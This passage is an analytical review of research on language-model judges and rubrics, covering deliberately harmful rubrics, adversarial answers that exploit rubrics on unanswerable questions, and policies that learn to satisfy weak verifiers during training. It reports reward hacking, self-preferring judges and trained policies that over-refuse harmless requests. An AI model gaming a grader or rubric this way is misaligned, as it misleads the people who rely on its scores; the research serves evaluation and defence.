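DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rubrics in the "randomly generated" column from general guidelines based on the original rubric, without feedback on how they performed. These rubrics weren't designed to do harm, but they lowered target accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points. Tuning on the benchmark alone had a less predictable effect on target accuracy, ranging from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.4. Benchmark accuracy rose slightly in all eight cases, so a developer would have taken the new rubric for an improvement.

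However, these "random" rubrics are not typical. For each pair, the researchers allowed up to 30 candidates and, among those that kept their benchmark accuracy, chose the one with the lowest target accuracy on a validation set. They then measured it on fresh data, so the loss is a fair estimate for that rubric, but the rubric is close to the worst of up to 30. The other two judges, Gemma and DeepSeek, were not used in the selection, so their results give some idea of how much it matters. With them, the same rubrics changed target accuracy by between −5.0 and +3.7 points, with an average change of −0.5 points, compared with −3.0 for Qwen.

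Some of the smaller changes may also be due to chance. Each test used 1,000 pairs, so if a new rubric flipped a fifth of the verdicts but was just as good overall, accuracy could still move by almost 3 points.

### Deliberately harmful rubrics

In the deliberate search, a language model repeatedly revised the rubric, and the researchers kept versions that preserved benchmark accuracy while lowering target accuracy. Target accuracy fell by as much as 9.5 points on helpfulness and 27.9 on safety. In the safety case, Qwen's accuracy on RMB fell almost to chance, while its benchmark accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6%.

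The loss of 27.9 points is an outlier. The paper's appendix reports three more pairs, with losses of 1.6, 3.2 and 3.9 points, and the median loss across all seven pairs is 4.6 points. The 1.6-point loss came from the same two safety datasets with their roles swapped, so that RMB was the benchmark.

The harmful rubrics look reasonable. One penalises extra context and unrequested explanations. Under that rubric, the judge chose a reply with a single self-introduction for a startup founder, although the dataset's label favoured one with several versions. In a safety example, someone asks a chatbot whether it cheats at games. The judge agreed with the label under the original rubric and favoured a reply that explained why cheating is unfair, but under the edited rubric it favoured a plain denial because the denial engaged less with the question.

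Both replies in that example are harmless, so preferring the shorter one is hardly a safety failure. A drop in agreement with the labels can therefore include some verdicts that are different but not worse. But the developers chose the labels as their standard, and a judge that matches them barely more often than a coin flip is useless for applying that standard.

Reading the rubrics is unlikely to expose the problem. In blind comparisons, the human reviewers and two language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. Ding and colleagues argue that this preference rules out a badly written rubric as the cause. The preference suggests that the edited rubrics are clear, but a clear rubric can still reward the wrong answers.

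The harm also carried over to other judges. When Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 used the rubrics developed on Qwen, target accuracy fell in all eight cases, by 2.1 to 21.7 points, while benchmark accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. Target accuracy fell by 8.4 points on average, compared with half a point for the randomly generated rubrics. When the researchers repeated the search with Gemma-3-12B, target accuracy again fell for every combination of judge and dataset. The judges all follow the same instructions, so an instruction to prefer the briefest safe reply pushes them all in the same direction.

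### Training on the resulting labels

Ding and colleagues then used the rubrics to train policies. Qwen3-14B labelled 20,000 pairs of responses from each dataset, once with the original rubric and once with the harmful one. The researchers trained small language models on each set of labels with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reward model. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the two policies' responses.

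Among the policies with about 8 billion parameters, the one trained with the harmful rubric won only 40.2% of comparisons on real-world questions and 41.7% on the safety target. It also lost on benchmark prompts, where the judge's accuracy had not fallen. Trained on benchmark data alone, it won 43.1% of comparisons for helpfulness and 33.7% for safety. When the training data also included the target, it won 23.9% on the safety benchmark.

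Two equally accurate sets of labels can train policies to behave differently. Random mistakes, like noise in a proxy score, do limited harm, but if most mistakes favour the shorter response, the policy learns to give short responses. The paper's examples include a policy that gives one-word answers to questions that need a short explanation, and another that refuses harmless requests.

In the helpfulness comparisons, however, DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies using a prompt that is almost word for word the original rubric, which naturally favours the policy trained with that rubric. On the targets, the other policy also won only around 40% of comparisons scored by two separate reward models, Skywork for helpfulness and Beaver for safety. This makes a real decline more likely, but no human evaluators compared the policies' responses.

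### Examples, votes and a second benchmark

The researchers tested three ways to reduce the damage: giving the judge a few examples of correct verdicts, taking a majority vote among the three judges, and requiring the rubric to keep its accuracy on a second benchmark. The table shows how many points of target accuracy were still lost with each method.

| Benchmark → target | No remedy | Examples | Majority vote | Second benchmark |
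|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback → real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| UltraFeedback → creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| hh-rlhf → PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The majority vote recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the comparison may understate the remaining loss. The researchers compared the vote under the harmful rubric with Qwen alone under the original one, but three judges voting under the original rubric might have done better than Qwen alone.

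Adding a second benchmark was the most useful remedy in three of the four cases, where it recovered 2.1 to 5.2 points. It recovered nothing in the fourth and worst case, where the second benchmark was the safety part of RewardBench. The harmful rubric raised Qwen's accuracy on that benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2%. A second benchmark helps only if it includes the kind of pair that the judge gets wrong when it uses the rubric.

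Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that majority voting gave consistent but diminishing gains when judges checked individual criteria. Voting can't remove a mistake that all the judges share, and using the same rubric is an obvious source of such mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns against treating agreement among language models as agreement with people, and reports that the gap between the two is widest for subjective rubrics.

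*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with newer judges and well-meant edits. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, without showing it any human labels. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their rank correlation with human experts did not detectably change (estimated change −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

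Clarifying an ambiguous criterion means choosing one reading of it, and the judges can all adopt a reading that the human annotators didn't share. On medical conversations and ordinary dialogue, the edits had no clear effect on agreement among the judges or between the judges and the annotators.

In the same study, Han and Kim also had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite each rubric once, without telling it where the judges disagreed or selecting among candidates. Agreement with humans changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. They did not test for drift between a benchmark and a target, but the result suggests that one careful rewrite usually does little harm. The danger is greater when developers generate many rubrics and choose among them using a score that doesn't detect the problem.

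### Rubrics for questions without an answer

Language models increasingly write the rubrics, often a new one for each question. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with rubrics they had written than with human-written ones, and that more computation did not close the gap. A benchmark of ordinary questions may also miss the worst failures, because a rubric that favors decisive answers will often favor correct ones on such questions.

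Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, therefore used questions that the available evidence can't answer. Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 169 such tasks and 48 answerable ones for comparison. Each task comes with a small set of documents and a question that presses for a firm conclusion. It also comes with a *certificate*, a written list of what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim. The test has four steps:

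1. A language model reads the question and the documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100. Its instructions don't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an adversarial answer, which aims for the highest score whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest answer that the researchers prepared in advance.
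4. Claude Opus 5 compares the adversarial answer with the certificate. In this role the researchers call it the *oracle*.

The rubric fails if

(adversarial score ≥ honest score) and (adversarial answer violates the certificate)

Like Roy and colleagues' Verified Fool Rate, this test counts a high score only if a separate check finds a violation. The Verified Fool Rate defines a high score by a fixed threshold, while this test requires the score to beat that of an honest answer.

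One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients, so no probability can be calculated from them. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" on the prevention criterion, on the grounds that no trials had taken place. This confuses a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect. The adversarial answer gave 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents don't support any figure, scored 36.

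### How often the generated rubrics failed

Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric-writing models on 150 of the tasks. They also report results on 45 hard tasks, chosen because the rubrics of at least two of three reference models had failed on them. For three of the models, they averaged the results over several rubrics per hard task.

| Rubric-writing model | 45 hard tasks, one rubric | 45 hard tasks, several rubrics | 150 tasks |
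|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42% | | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 63% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69% | | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 82% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 82% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | | 26% |

The 150 tasks are a better guide than the hard tasks to how often rubrics fail, though the hard tasks show the differences between models more clearly. The figures for the 150 tasks still depend on the mix of tasks. For rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the exploit rate was 52% to 60% when the evidence was insufficient, 16% to 24% when sources conflicted, and zero when the question rested on a false premise.

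For comparison with the hard-task results, the researchers tested two fixed rubrics. For the first, they turned each certificate directly into a rubric, and none of the 45 adversarial answers exploited it. The second was a crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging, and its exploit rate was 64%. The first result shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks, but the test is partly circular because the oracle used the same certificates.

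Rubrics from seven of the eleven models had a higher exploit rate than the crude rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly what to claim. This may be true, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because they chose the hard tasks because generated rubrics had failed on them, without selecting for failures of the crude rubric. With several rubrics per task, Claude Opus 4.8's rate falls to 63%, about the same as the crude rubric's. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are still clearly higher.

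The crude rubric also shows how easily a bad rubric can pass an ordinary check. On the answerable tasks, the researchers compared a correct answer with an evasive one and a confidently wrong one. The correct answer ranked first in all 144 cases under rubrics written by three Claude models, and in all 36 cases under the crude rubric. Yet the crude rubric failed on most of the hard unanswerable tasks.

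A general warning telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploit rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. The researchers did not check whether the warning also led to rubrics that reward needless refusals.

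All these rates are for an attacker who has read the rubric and is trying to beat it. In another test, on 18 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each question without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one with the highest score. None of the answers was honest on five of the tasks, but the top-scoring answer was honest on all the others. Choosing by the rubric therefore gave a dishonest answer 28% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing at random. The rubrics were useful for choosing among five answers, but reinforcement learning optimizes against a rubric much harder than picking the best of five does.

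### Changing the judge and the oracle

To check whether the results depended on Claude Haiku 4.5, Qin and colleagues rescored the same answers from 60 completed tests with Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, keeping the rubrics and oracle verdicts fixed. Switching judges changed which answer scored higher in 4 of the 60 tests but never changed the exploit verdict.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only ten verdicts could have changed. In the other 50 tests, the oracle had found no violation, so the exploit verdict would have been negative whatever the judge did. The choice of judge could still have a large effect that ten tests failed to show. All three judges were also Claude models.

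In practice, the oracle largely determines the exploit rate. Across 2,100 recorded combinations of task and test condition, the oracle found 522 violations, and in 514 of them the adversarial answer scored at least as high as the honest one. The researchers therefore ran a second swap, changing only the oracle while keeping 45 of Claude Opus 5's rubrics, the adversarial answers and the judge's scores fixed. The exploit rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the oracle, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

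The other two oracles also found all 15 of the violations that Claude Opus 5 found, so these are the most secure cases. The rest are unclear. In an earlier check, a researcher rated 40 answers without seeing the oracle's verdicts and agreed with Claude Opus on 38, but nobody has rated the disputed answers. GPT-5.6 Sol may simply have applied the certificates more strictly, since it also rejected three of the honest reference answers, and an audit found that each of them did break the certificate's written requirements, for example by leaving out a required figure.

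The 8% to 26% range is therefore specific to one oracle, and another oracle might double some of the figures. Claude Opus 5's first place is also less certain, because it checked the answers to its own rubrics and the researchers did not recompute the full ranking with the other oracles. Using GPT-5.5 as the attacker made little difference, producing 15 exploits on the hard tasks instead of 16.

### A different rubric on each attempt

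A model asked twice for a rubric will usually write two different ones. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks. On 27 of the tasks, some rubrics failed and others didn't, so testing only one could have produced either result.

Some of this variation occurs even when the rubrics stay the same. When the researchers repeated the test on 22 tasks with the same rubrics, 3 verdicts changed. If every task were equally prone to such changes, six runs with one rubric would give mixed verdicts on about 37% of tasks. The observed figure was 60%, so the choice of rubric probably matters, but the 37% estimate is very rough because it is based on only three changed verdicts.

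*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) separates variation in scoring from variation in rubric writing more cleanly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored a software project and wrote a rubric for fixing a particular bug, and GPT-5.4 used it to score proposed fixes from 0 to 1. On 100 tasks, the researchers compared scoring the same fixes five times with one rubric against scoring them with three rubrics that Claude wrote separately. The typical spread in scores (the standard deviation) was 0.020 with one rubric and about four times as large, 0.081, across rubrics.

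The usual validation figure hardly reflected this. The researchers measured how often a fix that passed the project's tests outscored one that failed, counting ties as half. This averaged between 0.82 and 0.84 for all three sets of rubrics. Yet an individual fix's score differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another, and the ranking of fixes for a given bug often changed too.

Rubrics that performed well on average also made many individual errors. Across all 500 tasks, 18% of the fixes that failed the tests scored at least as high as the average fix that passed, though some of those may have been good fixes that faulty tests rejected. Of the 500 official fixes, 47 scored below 0.5 on their own task's rubric, perhaps in some cases because the rubric required one particular approach. Gerek and colleagues advise comparing scores only between fixes judged with the same rubric.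 This prevents differences between rubrics from affecting the comparison, but it doesn't correct faults in the rubric used.

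## Swapping the judge

In a judge swap, a different judge rescores the same answers to the same questions with the same rubric. Gerek and colleagues instead had one judge score the same bug fixes with several rubrics.

Suppose two judges check the same 100 criteria. Both credit 50, both reject 30, only the first credits another 15, and only the second credits the last 5. The judges agree on 80% of the criteria, but a policy trained with the first judge could exploit only the 15 that this judge alone credits. The developer should therefore read those 15 cases and look for a pattern, such as credit for half-met criteria.

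A swap doesn't show which judge is right, so the second judge should be clearly stronger, or people should check some of the disagreements. A larger or newer model from the same family may have learned the same mistakes as the first judge, so a swap within a family mainly tests the effect of greater capability. A judge from another family is more likely to expose those mistakes. Researchers can also keep the same judge and remove its rubric, which tests the effect of the rubric.

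Some disagreements between judges arise only because one records its verdict incorrectly. In a trial run, Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a criterion requiring that an answer ask the user no follow-up questions, and a test answer made up entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly explained that the answer failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. Without the explanation, the error would have looked like a difference of judgment.

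### Weak and strong verifiers during training

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used judge swaps to follow a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through training. They trained it on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject they ran the training twice, once with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics and instructions. Any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore comes from the judges, not the rubric.

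To find out how much of the policy's progress was real, the researchers tested it on 300 questions per subject after every 25 training steps. They call a criterion *newly credited* if the training verifier marks it as met in the current test but did not in the previous one. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

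Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 5, and the whole panel rejects the last two. The exploitation rate is (2 + 5)/10, or 0.7. If one panel judge accepts the criterion with weight 5, that criterion no longer counts as exploited, and the rate falls to 0.2.

The table compares the two verifiers. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the verifier credited and most of the panel rejected, measured on answers from before training. The last column shows each verifier's agreement with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, as macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally.

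| Verifier and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 80.1 |

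The second and third columns of figures have different denominators. If a verifier credits 30 criteria out of 100 and 10 of those credits are wrong, it is wrong on 10% of all criteria but on a third of those it credits. The rise during training is more important. By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, almost two-thirds of the policy's new credit was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. For larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

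The exploitation rate can rise because wrong credits become more common or because correct ones become rarer, and both probably happened here. The researchers report more wrong credits as training went on, but the policy had also stopped making real progress. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept rising. The claim in the paper's abstract that gains under weak verifiers "do not transfer" to the panel is too strong, because the policy did improve by the panel's standard in the first half of training.

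Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count a criterion as exploited only when every panel judge rejects it. The rates are lower bounds only if these unanimous rejections are correct. Against the experts' labels, the rejections scored about 80 on macro-F1, so some of them were wrong. GPT-OSS-120B also agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did (79.4 to 81.3). When the panel rejected something that GPT-OSS-120B had credited, the panel may sometimes have been wrong, so the 15–28% is a less certain estimate of exploitation than the figures for GPT-4o mini.

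The expert scores also show that an ordinary accuracy test can be a poor guide to how a verifier will affect training. GPT-4o mini scored only 4 to 6 points below GPT-OSS-120B, but the policies trained with the two verifiers turned out very differently. Each combination of verifier and subject had only one training run, so the size of the difference could vary in a repeat experiment.

### The credits that only the training verifier gave

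The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the verifier and the panel and wrote one sentence on why the verifier had gone wrong in each case. The researchers then grouped the failures into three types:

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0%): the criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some of them. The dose-only answer about kidney disease is an example.
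- *Implicit content* (34.6%): the answer never states the required point, and the verifier infers it from the context or accepts a recommendation without the required reason.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%): the answer mentions a related idea or the right general topic, but not the specific claim that the criterion requires.

The most common specific failure, at 32.9% of all cases, was marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. This broke a clear rule in the grading instructions, which required every judge to return "true" only if an answer met all parts of a criterion.

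GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures are basic limitations of checking answers against rubrics. The method of classifying the failures could also have made quite different mistakes look alike, because one model described them all under instructions to leave out the subject matter, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted the descriptions.

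### An outside benchmark and a stopping signal

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The paper says that the first policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but its table of scores gives 19%:

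(0.2925 − 0.2773) ÷ (0.2925 − 0.2143) ≈ 0.19

The decline is small, but it came at about the same point in training as the decline in the panel's score, and it was measured with a different judge and rubrics written by doctors. This makes it less likely that the panel's quirks produced the result.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper signal. They showed the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy would find each answer with and without the rubric in its prompt:

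self-internalisation gap = average of [log p(answer without the rubric) − log p(answer with the rubric)]

Here log p is the average log-probability per token. If an answer's log p is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was useless for choosing when to stop. For the three sizes of policy trained on medical questions with GPT-4o mini, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the verifier's peak.

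The method works because the policy can follow a rubric much better when the rubric is in its prompt. Even before training, it scored 0.75 on the medical questions this way, about twice the best it ever scored without the rubric. But the gap only measures how far the policy has learned to meet the rubric's criteria, so it won't show whether those criteria are wrong.

### The same judges without the rubric

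Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubric by having the three panel judges compare answers with and without it. The answers came from the untrained policy and from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

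| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics explain much of these changes. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%, so adding another fact, warning or list often earned points and rarely lost any. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while its share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

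A better verifier reduced the loss in overall quality but didn't eliminate it. The medical policy lost 2.26 points when trained with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The science policy lost 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

However, "rubric-free" is a misleading name for the second test. The judges still had a list of five qualities, including conciseness, with descriptions of what different scores mean, which amounts to a general rubric. They also had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. A longer answer can therefore lose points for correctness even if the proportion of its claims that are false is the same as in a shorter one. This may well have happened, because answers that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims but not a higher proportion of them.

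The trained policy is therefore rated very differently under two sensible standards. It's unclear which standard patients or doctors would share, because no people compared the two policies' answers. The prompt favors short answers, which is still reasonable for medical advice, and the drop in relevance is harder to attribute to the instructions.

The effect was much smaller on HealthBench, where criteria that reward content carry 76.1% of the weight. Training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 0.21 to 0.31, but the judges' overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.24 points. HealthBench was a useful check on the verifier, but it is also based on rubrics and so has some of the same bias towards adding content.

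Removing a rubric has much less effect in other settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to each medical question, once with five criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two rankings agreed on the order of 91.5% of answer pairs and on the top answer 87.1% of the time. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, judgments with and without the rubric agreed on only 27.8% of the pairs that had a clear winner under both. The studies differ in many ways, but the contrast is most likely because the policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had been trained to satisfy the rubric. Rubric scores can match a judge's overall opinion on ordinary answers but stop matching it once a policy optimises for the rubric.

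### Larger and newer judges

Developers often replace a judge just because a newer model is available. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used eight judges to test what such upgrades achieve. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2, from M2 to M2.7. The judges scored the same answers from four datasets, three of which had pairs of answers to compare. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges.

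| Dataset | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

A judge about 19 times as large was much better on the tricky pairs but no better on PandaLM or the technical answers. Of the 18 single-step upgrades tested on the pairwise datasets, only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points. These are net figures, so changes in individual verdicts can cancel out. A developer who replaces a judge mid-project should therefore compare individual verdicts as well as accuracy.

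The order of the answers affected stronger judges less. On LLMBar, reversing it changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges'. The newest MiniMax model, M2.7, was at the top of that range, at 14.7%.

The largest changes came from having two judges debate. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the LLMBar pairs with a stronger model, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points from the first round to the last. But whenever the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and the researchers hadn't saved the judges' full responses. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from first-round verdicts that were unreadable rather than wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a reason to keep better records.

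### Why extra judges add so little

A common alternative to choosing one judge is to average several. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose k judges are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The share of one judge's error variance that remains in the average is

remaining variance = (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) ÷ k

Averaging three judges whose errors are independent (ρ = 0) leaves a third of the error variance of a single judge. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, then (1 + 2 × 0.6)/3, or 73%, remains. Adding more judges cannot bring this below 60%, because the judges share that part of the error.

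The reciprocal of the remaining variance gives an *effective number* of judges, which is how many independent judges would do as well. For three judges with a correlation of 0.6, it is about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates this number for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On three datasets, the judges decided how one sentence relates to another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses the same approach for ten open-weight judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) uses it for 21 combinations of judge and prompt for labelling products in online shops. The table also applies the formula to five votes from a single judge, using the error correlations that Yang and colleagues measured.

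| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 judge, asked repeatedly | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 |
| One MiniMax judge, asked repeatedly | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

Asking the same judge again adds almost no information when its errors are this consistent. Mixing judges helps, but a panel of 9 to 21 votes still provides only as much information as two to four independent votes. In SynthAVE, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family adds more information than a new prompt. The families still share many mistakes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that neither family, prompt style nor training seed explained most of the overlap.

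In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a formula that included the correlation between errors predicted the accuracy of juries to within 2 points, while the usual formula for independent votes was typically off by 8 or 9 points. This is better evidence of the effect of correlated errors than their clearest example of a disappointing jury. In that example, on LLMBar, one vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2% of the time. But a judge that is wrong more often than right gains nothing from independent votes. Three independent votes with that accuracy would produce a correct majority only about 44% of the time.

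Kohli found that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. The panel's accuracy on the three datasets was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, and the best judge's was 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. More elaborate voting methods barely helped. But a developer doesn't know in advance which judge will be best. It was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly chosen judge would be on average. In SynthAVE, the panel beat every individual judge.

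Panels may gain more when each judge scores a different quality. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges with separate rubrics for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and conciseness. They trained a small neural network to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. The overall ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor, so the study doesn't show that the judges can predict human ratings. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 49.8% for a simple average and 35.3% for the best single judge. A straight-line fit already reached 54.4%, so more than half of the network's gain over the simple average came from adjusting the scale.

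### Agreement as evidence

Nine judges can all give the same verdict and still be wrong. In Kohli's first dataset, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%). If they had made their mistakes independently, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. Some of the 29 apparent mistakes may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree.

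Agreement among the judges is still informative, since the majority was right only about 63% of the time when the verdict wasn't unanimous. A developer with a limited budget for human checking should start with the items the judges disagree on, but also check a sample of the unanimous ones.

Raising agreement is not a good goal in itself. When Han and Kim clarified the rubric clauses that divided their five judges most, the judges agreed more on news summaries but came no closer to the human experts. As a control, they edited an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric in the same way. Agreement among the judges barely changed, but their rank correlation with the experts was slightly higher than when the disputed clauses were clarified (0.516 versus 0.494). The correlation was also higher with the control edits on medical conversations and ordinary dialogue. None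 of these differences was statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that clarifying disputed clauses does harm. Still, the results give developers good reason not to choose between rubrics by how well the judges agree.

A disputed clause helps show where a rubric is ambiguous. Han and Kim suggest using a few human labels, or the original instructions to annotators, to decide what the clause should mean.

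### Judges and their own answers

Another reason to swap a judge is that it may favour its own answers. This bias is hard to measure, because a judge that is also the best model in the test should often prefer its own answers. Looking only at questions where the judge's answer was worse doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

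Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by keeping the judge the same and changing the author of the answer. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, measured again, and took the difference as the self-preference.

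For example, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It chose another model's wrong answer 42.1% of the time, so its self-preference was 23.3 percentage points. The table gives some results for other judges.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
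| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (general requests) | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
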